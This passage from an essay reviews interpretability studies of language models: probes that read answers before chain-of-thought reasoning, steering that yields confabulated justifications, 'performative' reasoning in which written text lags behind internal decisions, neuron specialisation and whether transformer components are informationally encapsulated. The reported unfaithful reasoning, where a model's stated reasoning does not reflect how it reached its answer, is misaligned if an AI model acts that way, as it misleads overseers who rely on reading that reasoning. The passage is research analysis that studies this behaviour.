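| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 9.4 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 9.7 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The models were usually right, so a high AUC alone doesn't show whether the probe detects the model's own answer or the correct one. Qwen2.5-1.5B's results on the anachronism questions suggest that it detects the model's own answer, including mistakes. The model got only 67.2% of these questions right after reasoning, but the probe still predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that detected the correct answer would have done much worse, unless most of the model's errors were replies that the researchers couldn't parse.

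The probes did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out the answer to this task during the chain of thought. That is plausible, but the detailed figures support it less clearly than the averages do. Reasoning helped almost as much with sport, where most of the probes did well. Within logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 89.6%), yet the probes predicted its answers best. They did worst on Gemma 2 2B, which gained nothing from reasoning.

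### Prediction, leaning or commitment

An early answer that a probe can read might be only a prediction of the final answer, which the model never uses, just as LLaVA-OneVision-S seemed not to use what its image encoder registered. It might instead be a leaning, which makes the model more likely to answer "yes" but can be overridden by good reasons for "no". Or it might be a commitment, which the model keeps even when its reasoning supports a different answer. Only a commitment would resemble the fear that continues after a person has judged a dog harmless.

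All three would give the probe a high AUC, so only an intervention can begin to distinguish them. The probe result alone doesn't justify calling the answer "pre-committed".

Cox and colleagues first took 50 correct answers for each combination of model and task and replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, so that the model had to answer immediately. In 18 of the 20 combinations, no more than 20% of the answers changed, so for most of these questions the models didn't need the reasoning they had written.

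This result also suggests that a weak probe doesn't rule out an early answer. On logical deduction, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B kept all 50 of their answers without reasoning, although the probes had AUCs of only about 0.7. Either the models could reach those answers quickly in a form that a simple probe at one position couldn't read, or they had a general preference for one answer that happened to be right in these cases.

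The researchers then had GPT-5 make small edits to the model's reasoning, such as adding a negation, so that it implied the wrong answer without stating it. Replacing the original reasoning with this version changed more than half of the answers to the anachronism questions in every model, and 78% in two models, even though the probe had predicted these answers almost perfectly. In most cases, then, the model was not committed to the answer the probe had detected, since a few altered sentences could override it. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that later reasons can defeat them.

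The answers about social acceptability were just as easy to predict from activations before the model reasoned, but they were much harder to change. Misleading reasoning changed between 10% and 38% of them. A high AUC is therefore a poor guide to how firmly a model will hold an answer. The answers that did not change fit the definition of persistence, but the models were right to keep them. It may also be hard to write a convincing argument, through small edits alone, that "keeping things clean" is unacceptable.

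This may not fully apply to ordinary use, because the misleading text came from outside the model. When a model writes its own reasoning, an early leaning can influence which facts it mentions, so it may rarely produce an argument that would change its answer. An early answer that is easy to overturn can therefore still decide the outcome nearly every time.

### Pushing the answer towards yes or no

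To test whether the early answer has any effect, Cox and colleagues steered the models along the direction that the probe had found. At the layer where the probe worked best, they changed the activations at every token the model wrote:

x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer, increasing the strength from 2 to 20 in steps of 2. For comparison, they pushed with equal force in random directions at right angles to w. If steering merely disrupts the model, the random directions should also change its answers.

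Pushing activations along w changed more answers than pushing them in a random direction for every model and task. But strong random pushes also tended to change about half the answers, as one would expect if the model were guessing. The contrast was clearest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, where random pushes did less damage. So w influences the answers in these models as well as predicting them.

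The steered models often wrote bad arguments for their new answers. When asked whether it is plausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw, one model said no without steering. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. The researchers call this confabulation, because the conclusion follows from a premise the model made up. In "non-entailment", the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" to be implausible.

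A third kind of failure, "hallucination", was more common than either. In these replies a premise is false and the conclusion also doesn't follow. When GPT-5-mini, which did the sorting, classified a random sample of 200 steered replies for the second time, it labelled 122 as hallucination, 41 as confabulation and 35 as non-entailment. Its labels matched its first ones in 81.5% of cases. One of the replies relied on the non-existent word "choyevness". The reasoning was incoherent in most of the sample, which weakens Cox and colleagues' argument that confabulation shows the models could still reason coherently, and so that steering hadn't simply broken them. The comparison with random directions is better evidence that it hadn't.

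Non-entailment is the most interesting result for the question of conflict, because the model's written reasoning supports one answer and the model gives another. The experiment seems to have produced persistence. However, the researchers were still pushing the model's activations when it wrote its final answer, so the push may have changed the "yes" or "no" directly, without the early leaning playing any part. They acknowledge this and suggest distinguishing the two explanations by stopping the push before the final answer.

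It is also unclear what the direction represents. When the researchers converted it into words using the model's final step, which normally turns a vector into token probabilities, they found some general terms such as "impossible" for the anachronism task. They conclude that the probe reads a concept like implausibility, from which the answer follows, rather than a representation of the answer "A" itself. For Gemma 2 2B, though, the top words include "fortawesome" and "severally", which have no obvious connection with implausibility or the answer. If the researchers' interpretation is right, the model has classified the sentence before it reasons, which is a fast evaluation in the ordinary sense, but it may or may not have also selected its answer by then.

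### Models trained to reason

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The probes did considerably worse than in the other models, except on anachronisms, where the AUC was again above 0.9. Even on anachronisms, where the probes could read the early answer, steering changed hardly more answers than a random push did.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning makes the final answer depend more on the text of the reasoning. They also allow that their steering method may not work well on reasoning models, and another experiment gives some support to that possibility. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) examined whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call an external tool. A probe could predict the decision before the model wrote anything, and steering influenced both the reasoning and the decision. This shows that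 training a model to reason doesn't always remove the influence of an early decision. It doesn't contradict the result for GPT-OSS 20B, because deciding to use a tool may depend on little more than the kind of request, which a model can detect at once.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final choice among four options in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations so far. They also cut off the reasoning and made the model answer. Finally, they gave only the text to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had it identify which answer, if any, the original model had settled on.

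On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the reader of the text became accurate only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the reader improved during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text also lagged behind its activations on the hard questions, though by less than on MMLU.

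They call the reasoning on easy questions "performative" because the model goes on writing as if it hadn't decided. The word may be too strong. A student who is fairly sure of an answer can still check it, and her working isn't a performance if finding a mistake would change her mind. On MMLU, the checking seldom mattered, because stopping when the probe was confident cut the number of tokens by up to 80% at similar accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it cut them by 30%. Almost all the moments when the model backtracked or announced a sudden realisation came in responses where the probe registered a large change, so these at least seem to be genuine signs of uncertainty.

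In Boppana and colleagues' experiments, probes that read a single token's activations did no better than chance, while the successful probes combined activations from the whole text so far. If they had tried only single-token probes, they might have concluded that these models had no early answers. Single-token probes did work for Cox and colleagues, but their task was easier because they always read the same position and had only two answers to separate.

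### A first guess that prolongs the reasoning

Dang and colleagues introduce the problem with an example in which DeepSeek-R1 is asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry" and gives a quick "2" and a considered "3". The full chain of thought shows that both answers came up in the same run. The model spelled out the word, found three r's, and then wrote "But I must be wrong because I remember strawberry having two Rs". It counted again, got three, and expressed the same doubt. After several more rounds it answered 3.

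This case is much closer to that of the woman and the dog than two answers from two runs would be. The model had reached a conclusion through reasoning, and it stuck with that conclusion even though a contrary impression kept returning. The case also fits Brady's description of recalcitrant fear as wasted effort, since the model kept checking something it had already established.

However, the text may not show what made the model keep reasoning, so Dang and colleagues looked for the same effect across many questions. They split the questions into two halves by the distance between each question's 64 direct answers and its reasoned answer. Across three reasoning models and three sets of questions (counting letters in words, logic puzzles and the 2024 AIME), reasoning was 21% to 43% longer in the half where the direct answers were further from the reasoned answer.

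Hard questions could cause both bad guesses and long reasoning. To rule this out, the researchers measured how much a model wrote before it first reached an answer. Within a task, this amount was mostly similar for good and bad guesses, and the extra text came after the first answer. The exception was DeepSeek-R1 on the logic puzzles, which reached its first answer sooner on the questions where its guesses were best. The AIME figures are weak evidence by themselves, because each half has only 15 problems and lengths vary so much (the standard deviations are mostly over 5,000 tokens) that even the 43% difference could be chance.

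Better evidence comes from two interventions on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. In the first, the researchers deleted the question as soon as the model reached an answer, and let it continue with only its own reasoning to look at. They calculated how much of the later text disappeared:

r = (original length − length after deletion) / (original length − length at first answer)

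On the 2024 AIME, the model reached its first answer after 5,023 tokens on average and stopped after 10,796. With the question deleted, it stopped after 7,706, which removed 3,090 of the 5,773 tokens that had followed the first answer (r ≈ 53%). On the other four sets, r was between 31% and 36%. Accuracy fell by about half a point on letter counting and rose on the harder sets, though the rise on AIME was only one more problem solved in 2024 and three more in 2025.

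Deleting the question seemed to weaken the effect of the guess in particular, as well as shortening the reasoning in general. On letter counting in Chinese, reasoning in the half with bad guesses was 31.5% longer than in the other half before the deletion and 15.2% longer after it. On the 2024 AIME, the difference fell from 43.1% to 12.5%. The deletion also left the model with nothing to check its answer against, which could shorten the reasoning however good the guess was, but that alone should have shortened both halves by similar proportions.

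The second intervention changed the guess itself by training the model on statements such as "There are 3 letters 'r' in the word 'strawberry'", with 50 phrasings for each word. The researchers taught the model a wrong number for 500 words where its guesses had been close to its reasoned answers. Its reasoning about those words then averaged 454.9 tokens, compared with 355.5 for a model trained on wrong statements about other words. They taught it the right number for 500 words where its guesses had been far off, and its reasoning averaged 412.1 tokens, compared with 600.8 in the corresponding control.

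This is the best evidence that a bad guess *causes* longer reasoning, because the controls had the same kind of training. Training on wrong numbers also lowered accuracy to 83.4%, compared with 89.5% in the control, so in some cases the model seems to have given the number it was trained on instead of the one it counted. But the training may have changed more than the fast evaluation. A model that has read 50 times that a word contains two r's may use that as a fact in its reasoning, and not only as a first impression.

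Dang and colleagues suggest that the guess keeps its influence because the model attends to the question again as it reasons. In layers 21 to 30 of the model's 48, attention to the question rose to more than four times its usual level when the model was about to write a word like "wait". Attention to earlier results rose less sharply. According to the main text, other layers show the same trend, but according to the appendix, their attention isn't particularly high at these points, so the effect probably belongs to the middle of the network. The rise in attention also doesn't show what information the model took from the question, which might have been the guess or just the spelling of the word in the question.

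Probes provide limited evidence that a fast evaluation persists during reasoning, which the answers alone couldn't show. From the activations at the question's tokens, the researchers could predict the model's usual direct answer with 85% accuracy, in a test where half of those direct answers were wrong. Well into the model's reasoning, at points where it was about to reconsider, they could still predict that answer with over 72% accuracy. But the question's words remain in the context, and this probe was a small neural network that could have learned which words lead to which mistakes. It may have reconstructed the guess from those words when the model was no longer representing it.

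Another test suggests that the guess soon loses most of its influence on the answer. The researchers took 100 questions where the model usually guessed 2 but correctly reasoned its way to 3, and made it answer after each sentence of its reasoning. On average, the bias toward 2 was no longer noticeable after one step, once the model had spelled out the word. On the questions with the strongest bias, it faded gradually. So for most of these words, the fast evaluation doesn't determine the final answer, but it still seems to make the model take longer, as people do on problems where intuition and logic conflict.

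Dang and colleagues tried four existing methods for shortening reasoning, two that retrain the model and two that intervene while it writes. All four shortened the reasoning about letter counts, but it was still 27% to 46% longer where the guesses were worse. In extreme cases the model repeated the same text indefinitely. It had guessed right in only 4.4% of those cases, compared with 17.3% overall.

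### A rough estimate inside an addition

To explain where such guesses come from, Dang and colleagues cite *Circuit Tracing* (2025), in which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" without writing out any steps. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that uses simpler units called features. Each feature tends to respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number that ends in 6. They then traced which features contributed to the answer.

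They found several paths working in parallel. One uses only the final digits, and determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Another estimates the sum at about 92 from the rough sizes of the two numbers, and a third works at a precision in between. The paths combine near the end to give 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5.

The stand-in might work differently from the model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the account by suppressing features in the model itself, reversing their activity. When they suppressed the feature for a final 6, the rest of the final-digit path weakened, the rough estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which is what one would get by keeping the tens digit and adding 9 to 9. But suppressing the feature for a final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that the same logic predicts, so they warn against reading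 too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the features for rough size impaired the estimate but not the final-digit path.

This shows that a model can form a rough estimate within a single pass, separately from a more exact calculation. The estimate of 92 supplies the first digit of 95 and doesn't compete with it as an answer, so this case differs from the conflict between "2" and "3" in "strawberry". The two paths also don't correspond to fast and slow thinking, because the model wrote no reasoning and both paths are parts of one fast evaluation. They are a case of functional specialisation, in which different parts do different jobs and the model uses both to produce the answer.

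Other models may divide up addition differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) attributes simple sums to separate circuits for the hundreds, tens and units, which work independently and in parallel. On that account, each circuit produces an exact digit, so no rough estimate of the whole sum is needed.

The method could still help with the harder case, the "strawberry" question. Researchers could trace it to look for features that favour "2" and check whether these stay active after the model has counted three r's. If suppressing those features stopped the recounting without changing the count, this would link the first guess to the recounting far more directly than attention or a probe can.

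## Whether any part of a transformer is informationally encapsulated

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path finds the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. These paths are specialized, but to be modules on Fodor's account they would also have to be encapsulated, meaning closed to information held elsewhere. A radiologist who reads only X-rays is specialized, and she would also be encapsulated if she saw nothing except the film.

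A part of a transformer could likewise be specialised without being encapsulated. It could also have access to most of the information in the model but not to the prompt's instructions or the conclusions of the model's chain of thought. These are the closest things a model has to a person's goals and beliefs, so this lack of access would be the counterpart of cognitive impenetrability. Cognitive impenetrability matters most for the comparison with recalcitrant fear, because such fear persists despite the person's judgement that there is no danger.

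### Neurons that serve one kind of task

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for specialisation in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains that they associate with different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about other people.

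Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron, meaning a single unit inside an MLP, they estimated

importance = (activation on the original problem − activation on the altered one) × gradient

where the gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activation would shift the model's preference between the two answers. A neuron therefore scores highly only if it responds differently to the two problems and the answer depends on it.

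Han and colleagues then compared the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task. The average overlap was 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% across domains. When they replaced the activations of one task's important neurons with those from the altered problem, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Disrupting the neurons important for language introduced grammatical errors but left the reasoning largely intact, while disrupting those important for physical reasoning produced wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

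The separation was weaker in some domains. Disrupting neurons important for social reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.9% on other social tasks and by 2.0% on non-social tasks. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. The grouping in the larger models is therefore less likely to reflect only vocabulary, since GPT-2 can also distinguish words about people from words about objects.

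The experiment is good evidence of specialisation, but it didn't test encapsulation. It identified the neurons that a task depends on, but not what information can influence them. The two problems in each pair differed only in a detail relevant to the task. To test whether other information can influence the neurons for physical reasoning, researchers would have to keep the physical problem the same and change something else, such as an instruction about how to treat it.

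The design of a transformer also gives no reason to expect specialised neurons to be encapsulated. They read from the residual stream, which carries what earlier layers have written, regardless of domain. Han and colleagues suggest that early layers parse the sentence and later ones reason about the result. Such reasoning neurons would be specialised but would still depend on information from elsewhere.

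Part of the confusion comes from the word "modular". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, H. Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban use "module" for any functionally specialised mechanism. Han and colleagues' title is justified in that sense but not in Fodor's.

How specialised neurons seem also depends on how researchers measure them. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) compared how active each neuron was on four groups of academic subjects, such as biomedicine and the humanities. A neuron with no preference would show 25% of its activity on each group. In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, none of the 939,008 neurons showed more than 60% on one group. When the paper compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code instead, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons passed that threshold.

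Armstrong and colleagues conclude that dedicated neurons form only where the training data divides into sets with different tokens, as Chinese and English do. Han and colleagues' physical and social tasks were both in English, so their results count against this restriction. A neuron could be equally active on two kinds of problem but affect the answer to only one, so measuring activity and measuring effect on the answer can give different results. Armstrong and colleagues' results are also consistent with some specialisation by subject. Switching off the neurons that most favoured one group of subjects did up to 2.4 times as much damage to performance on that group as on the others.

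Specialised neurons can serve more than one purpose. Switching off the 2% of neurons most selective for code lowered accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than switching off random neurons did, even though the problems were written in English.

A model may be unable to use in one language some of what it learned in another. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) reports that models can learn the same thing separately in each form in which they meet it, such as English and Swahili. In small models, early learning in several languages was almost entirely compartmentalised. If a model can't use in English a fact it learned from Swahili text, its processing of English lacks access to something stored elsewhere in its weights, which is close to Fodor's idea of encapsulation. But the two stores are separate because training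 failed to connect them, and nothing in the architecture keeps them apart. If a prompt states the fact in Swahili, the model can attend to it when processing the English words that follow.

### Syntax heads that respond to meaning

McGee and Blank (2024), in *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models*, tested closure more directly by studying attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute their own pattern of attention between words. Some heads seem to specialise in grammar. One in the seventh layer of BERT, for instance, links direct objects to their verbs. In 86% of cases, the head's strongest attention from the object was to its verb. A rule that always picked the word two places back would have been right only 40% of the time.

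McGee and Blank reasoned that if syntax is encapsulated anywhere in a model, it is most likely to be in such heads. They wrote 50 pairs of sentences for each of several grammatical relations. One pair was "The guide showed the visitor a sculpture" and "The guide showed the sculpture a visitor". Both sentences have the same grammar, so a head that tracked only grammar should link "showed" to the direct object equally strongly in each.

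They tested four relations in BERT and three in GPT-2. In every case except the indirect object in BERT, the head gave the correct link less attention when the sentence was implausible. In four cases, the head also gave more attention to word pairs that would have made sense together but didn't have the grammatical relation being tested, such as "showed" and "sculpture" in the second sentence. The direct-object heads in both models gave this wrong pair more attention than the right one, so meaning sometimes outweighed the grammatical link.

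The heads may have been responding to how predictable the words were rather than to plausibility itself. McGee and Blank point out that implausible combinations are also rarer in training data. They suggest adding sentences that are sensible but surprising, such as one in which the guide shows the visitor a cyanotype (an old kind of photographic print).

The difference matters because an encapsulated system may use its own store of information. A defender of Fodor could say that a head's weights record which words usually go together, and that the head uses no other information. Defenders have said the same about speech. When a cough covers the "s" in "legislatures", listeners still hear the word, possibly because the speech system has its own dictionary. But listeners also hear "wheel" in "the *eel is on the axle" and "peel" in "the *eel is on the orange". A dictionary alone can't explain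 that, since it contains both words.

A similar test would work for attention heads. Researchers could put the guide and the sculpture in a story where statues come to life and tour a museum of people. If the story restored the head's attention to the correct link, information from well outside the sentence would be affecting the head, and a private list of word pairs couldn't explain the change.

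The definition is also hard to apply to a transformer because a head works only with its own weights and the vectors it receives. If everything in those vectors counts as input, every head is encapsulated by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids this result for minds by distinguishing a system's inputs from the information it draws on as it works. For a model, researchers have to decide in advance which information belongs to a head's task, as McGee and Blank did when they treated grammar as the task and meaning as outside information.

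The experiment used 12-layer versions of BERT, from 2018, and GPT-2, from 2019. Neither model was built to follow instructions or reason before answering. The result is strong evidence against the idea that specialisation in a transformer leads to encapsulation, but it doesn't establish that every specialised part of a current model is equally open to outside information.

Tests of newer models, which examine behaviour instead of individual heads, also suggest a lack of encapsulation. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave five frontier models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and asked for a story. The word never appeared, but another model could still identify it from the story's themes and setting up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the instruction to hide the word was stronger, the models steered so far away from it that the guesser tended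 to guess wrong, so the secret still influenced the writing.

Models also let the characters they play use information those characters shouldn't have. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) describes scenes in which a character can't hear, see or understand some event. Characters used the event even when the prompt marked it as inaccessible. The net rate of such use was 74.7 percentage points for speech they couldn't hear and 35.6 for speech in a language they didn't know. In these cases, the user asked for a kind of encapsulation that the model couldn't provide. Some component could still be encapsulated even if the model as a whole isn't, but the results make it harder to assume that a model ignores an instruction because some component can't access it.

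### What the causal mask closes off

Some parts of a transformer lack access to certain information because of its architecture. The clearest example is the causal mask, which stops each position in the text from attending to later ones.

Before the first layer, the vector at position t depends only on the token there and its position. In the first layer, attention adds information from positions 1 to t and nowhere else, and the MLP works on each position separately. The new vector at t therefore depends only on the first t tokens. The second layer combines vectors that each depend only on tokens up to their own position, so the same is true of its output, and so on to the top. In symbols,

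hₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ)

where hₜ is the vector at position t in any layer and x₁ to xₜ are the tokens so far. If a question Q comes first and a chain of thought R follows it, then

h at the question's tokens = f(Q)

h at the answer = f(Q, R)

Nothing the model writes while reasoning can change the activations at the question's tokens. If those activations encode a leaning towards the habitual answer, they will still encode it while the model generates reasoning for a different one.

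The model finishes computing the question's activations before the reasoning exists, so it would be misleading to call them encapsulated from the reasoning. Similarly, a woman's first glimpse of a dog isn't encapsulated from what she learns about the dog ten minutes later. Her fear is recalcitrant because it keeps arising when she looks at the dog, even though she already knows what she has learned about it.

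An instruction in the prompt is a better comparison, because the whole prompt exists before the model starts to process it. In the task that redefines π, for example, a user could write "Redefine π as 462. What is the first digit of π?" or put the question before the instruction. The table shows which parts of the prompt each group of tokens can use.

| Tokens | Instruction first | Question first |
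|---|---|---|
| The question | Instruction and question | Question only |
| The instruction | Instruction only | Question and instruction |
| The reasoning and the answer | Both | Both |

When an instruction gives π a new value, the vector for "π" in the question can include that value only if the instruction comes first. If the question comes first, the causal mask blocks the instruction from reaching that vector, so the vector is exactly what it would have been without the instruction and may still favour 3. This is a real case of informational encapsulation, because the blocked information was available in the prompt.

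But this closure applies to a position rather than a component. The same heads and MLPs process the instruction and, a few tokens later, the answer, when the question is available. If the question comes first, the instruction's tokens can combine the two, and the answer can draw on the result. The model can answer 4 in either order. A mental module is supposed to stay closed every time it runs, whereas the weights that processed "π" without the instruction can use the instruction in the next sentence.

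Developers can also remove this restriction. *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) describes a method that lets tokens within a block of the prompt attend to each other in both directions and keeps the causal mask only for the text the model writes.

### When order changes the answer

Ok and Lee (2026) found in *Lost in the Prompt Order* that the order of a prompt matters a good deal, which suggests that later tokens can't always make up for what earlier ones lacked. They tested 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about short passages. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options. It fell to 54.5% when the passage came after them, almost the same as when the models had no passage at all.

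There are two other possible explanations for the models' lower accuracy when the passage comes last. The models might rarely have seen that format in training, but five worked examples of it raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. They might also have forgotten the options by the end of a long passage, but they could repeat the options slightly more accurately in that order.

Ok and Lee attribute the gap to the mask. When the options come first, their vectors can't include information from the passage, so the model has to compare the options and passage at the last position, with only as many steps as one pass allows. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points. They also copied the options' activations from a run with the passage first into a run with the passage last, which raised accuracy by 6.0 points. The second result is better evidence because copying the activations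 supplied the information that the mask had blocked and left the prompt unchanged.

A further experiment probably overstates the effect. Ok and Lee kept the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it, and accuracy fell to 42.5%. That is 12 points lower than with the passage last, where the options can't attend to it either. The block must have lowered accuracy in some other way too, perhaps because the models had never processed text with attention blocked like this.

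The explanation also accounts poorly for how the effect varied with the position of the right answer. Moving the passage to the end lowered scores by 22.4 points when the right answer was A but only 9.9 when it was D. Ok and Lee point out that D is nearer to the passage, but the causal mask prevents all four options from attending to it. The same difference could arise if models tend to choose D when the passage is hard to use.

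The causal mask alone doesn't determine which order is better, because it keeps whichever part comes first from being influenced by the other. If the passage comes first, the representations of its tokens can't depend on the question. The experiments suggest that this does less harm than putting the options first, which keeps their representations from depending on the passage.

Models without a strict causal mask showed much smaller gaps. The gap was 2.3 points in the Flan-T5 family, which reads the whole prompt in both directions before answering. It was close to zero in Dream, a language model that can attend in both directions and generates text by gradually filling in missing tokens. It was also close to zero in BERT and similar models, but that may mean little, since a model that only guesses will do equally badly in either order.

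Written reasoning should help, since every reasoning token comes after the full prompt, but accuracy in the 21 models was lower when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy with the passage last fell to 50.6%, and the gap narrowed from 14.7 points to 7.5 only because accuracy with the passage first fell even more. Ok and Lee caution that they scored answers with and without reasoning differently. Their appendix also lists a 16-token output limit for all experiments, which would leave hardly any room to reason if it applied here.

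The result for Gemini 3 Flash is more convincing. Its gap fell from 11.8 points to 2.0 with step-by-step reasoning. For that model, the information that the mask kept from the options was still available, and a few more steps were enough to use it.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) fits this account. Giving a model its whole prompt twice lets the tokens of the second copy attend to everything in the first. This improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened none when models such as Gemini, GPT and Claude answered without reasoning, but it made little difference when they reasoned. The paper also observes that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning often learn to repeat parts of the user's request, which would give them a second copy of those parts.

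*PARTREP* (2026) finds that repeating only the least predictable tokens keeps most of the benefit of repetition. That makes sense if the model can get most of the information in predictable tokens from the surrounding text.

Ok and Lee varied the position of passages rather than instructions. A short instruction may be easier to use when it comes late. Their gaps were smaller for short passages (6 to 7 points) than for long ones (21 to 25), though the short and long passages came from different sets of questions. Their finding suggests that if a model ignores an instruction that comes after the question, researchers should try moving it to the front before they conclude that the habit resists instructions. If the habit persists with the instruction in front, the mask can't be the reason.

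### Image encoders that never read the question

A standard image encoder comes closer to a Fodorian module than anything inside the language model. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) explains that such an encoder processes a picture without regard to the user's question. If v is the encoder's output and E the encoder, then

v = E(picture)

and the prompt doesn't appear in the equation. A user can write "ignore what chickens normally look like" or "count carefully", and v will be the same to the last decimal place. The encoder is also specialised, starts whenever there is a picture, and uses nothing but the picture and its own weights.

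This encapsulation can extend into the language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes a common design in which the picture's vectors come before the words. A causal mask prevents the picture's positions from drawing on the question that follows. The model first combines the two at the question's positions, which can attend to the picture.

Language can't affect the encoder while it runs, but it can affect what an encoder learns to register during training. CLIP's image encoder, for example, learned from pictures paired with text. In the terms Aliffi applies to fear, such an encoder is open over time but closed at the moment.

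But the encoder's closure doesn't explain the clearest failures on altered pictures. Those mistakes seem to arise in the language model, which has access to both the picture and the instruction, and the closed encoder is the part that could have corrected them.

Closure could still cause other errors. An encoder that doesn't receive the question can't focus on a chicken's legs when the user asks about them, so its output may lack the detail needed to answer. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* reports that giving the encoder the question raised average scores on nine tests by 1.5 points in a model with one billion parameters and 1.3 points in one with three billion. Gains reached 6 points on tasks such as reading documents. On average, closure to the question seems to lower these models' scores only slightly, but it matters more when the answer depends on a small part of a crowded picture.

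Models can also be built without closed encoders. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) trains an encoder whose output changes with a written instruction, and *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) studies vision-language models that have no separate encoder.

### Fixed weights and cognitive impenetrability

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, describes any transformer with frozen weights as "cognitively impenetrable", a description that would apply to the whole model, not only its encoder. He reasons that the weights are the same for every prompt, so the model gives different answers to different tasks only because one fixed function receives different text. He says the same of mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each input to a few of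 many subnetworks, because the router's weights are fixed too.

Dalla Riva also argues that no prompt can add to the distinctions a model can make. He defines these as all the pairs of situations for which at least one prompt would produce different outputs. If a model responds identically to two dialects under every possible prompt, no instruction will make it tell them apart. This limit is real, but it follows from the definition, because the set already includes every distinction a prompt could bring out. An instruction can still make the model use a distinction it would otherwise ignore, which is what someone who writes "ignore what is normal" hopes to achieve.

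A system is impenetrable in Pylyshyn's sense if a person's beliefs and goals can't influence its *operations*, which can change while its rules stay fixed. A pocket calculator's circuits are fixed, but what it does depends on which keys the user presses. The connections in a person's brain change very little in the second she spends looking at the Müller-Lyer lines, but that doesn't show that her beliefs have no effect on how the lines look.

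McGee and Blank's experiment is a direct counterexample, because the syntax heads of BERT and GPT-2 responded to the meaning of the sentence even though the models' weights stayed the same throughout. With an instruction such as the one that redefines π, the change in a model's answer can also fit the content of the instruction, as Pylyshyn requires. A model that answers 4 has given the answer that the instruction supports, rather than merely reacting to extra words.

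Dalla Riva recognises that a model's activations vary with the context, but he distinguishes them from its encoding, which he defines by the situations that the model's behaviour treats as the same. He wants to work out which distinctions next-token training preserves, and the theory he uses requires a single encoding that stays fixed across tasks. He calls this requirement "cognitive impenetrability". The name is harmless within the proof, but it would be a mistake to infer from it that instructions and reasoning can't influence how a model processes a question.

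His use of the opposite term, "cognitive penetration", confirms how far the two ideas differ, because he applies it to retraining a model for a particular task. Such retraining is closer to a person's phobia fading over four weeks of therapy than to a belief changing a perception at once.

Because a model's weights are fixed, a habit that an instruction overrides in one conversation returns in the next. But fixed weights don't explain why the model sometimes follows the habit despite an instruction in the same conversation, since the weights are just as fixed when it follows the instruction.

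### Measuring degrees of encapsulation

A defender of modules can reply that encapsulation comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a system is encapsulated "to the extent that" it can't access information stored elsewhere. A group of neurons might respond strongly to one kind of problem and only weakly to instructions, which could be enough to make a habit hard to override.

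Some weaker versions of the requirement are too easy to meet. The philosopher Peter Carruthers distinguishes narrow-scope encapsulation, in which a system can't use any outside information, from wide-scope encapsulation, in which at least some outside information is unavailable to it. Almost every part of a transformer is encapsulated in the wide sense, including heads that respond to meaning, because the computation at each position can't use later text. It is more useful to ask how much a particular kind of outside information changes what a part does.

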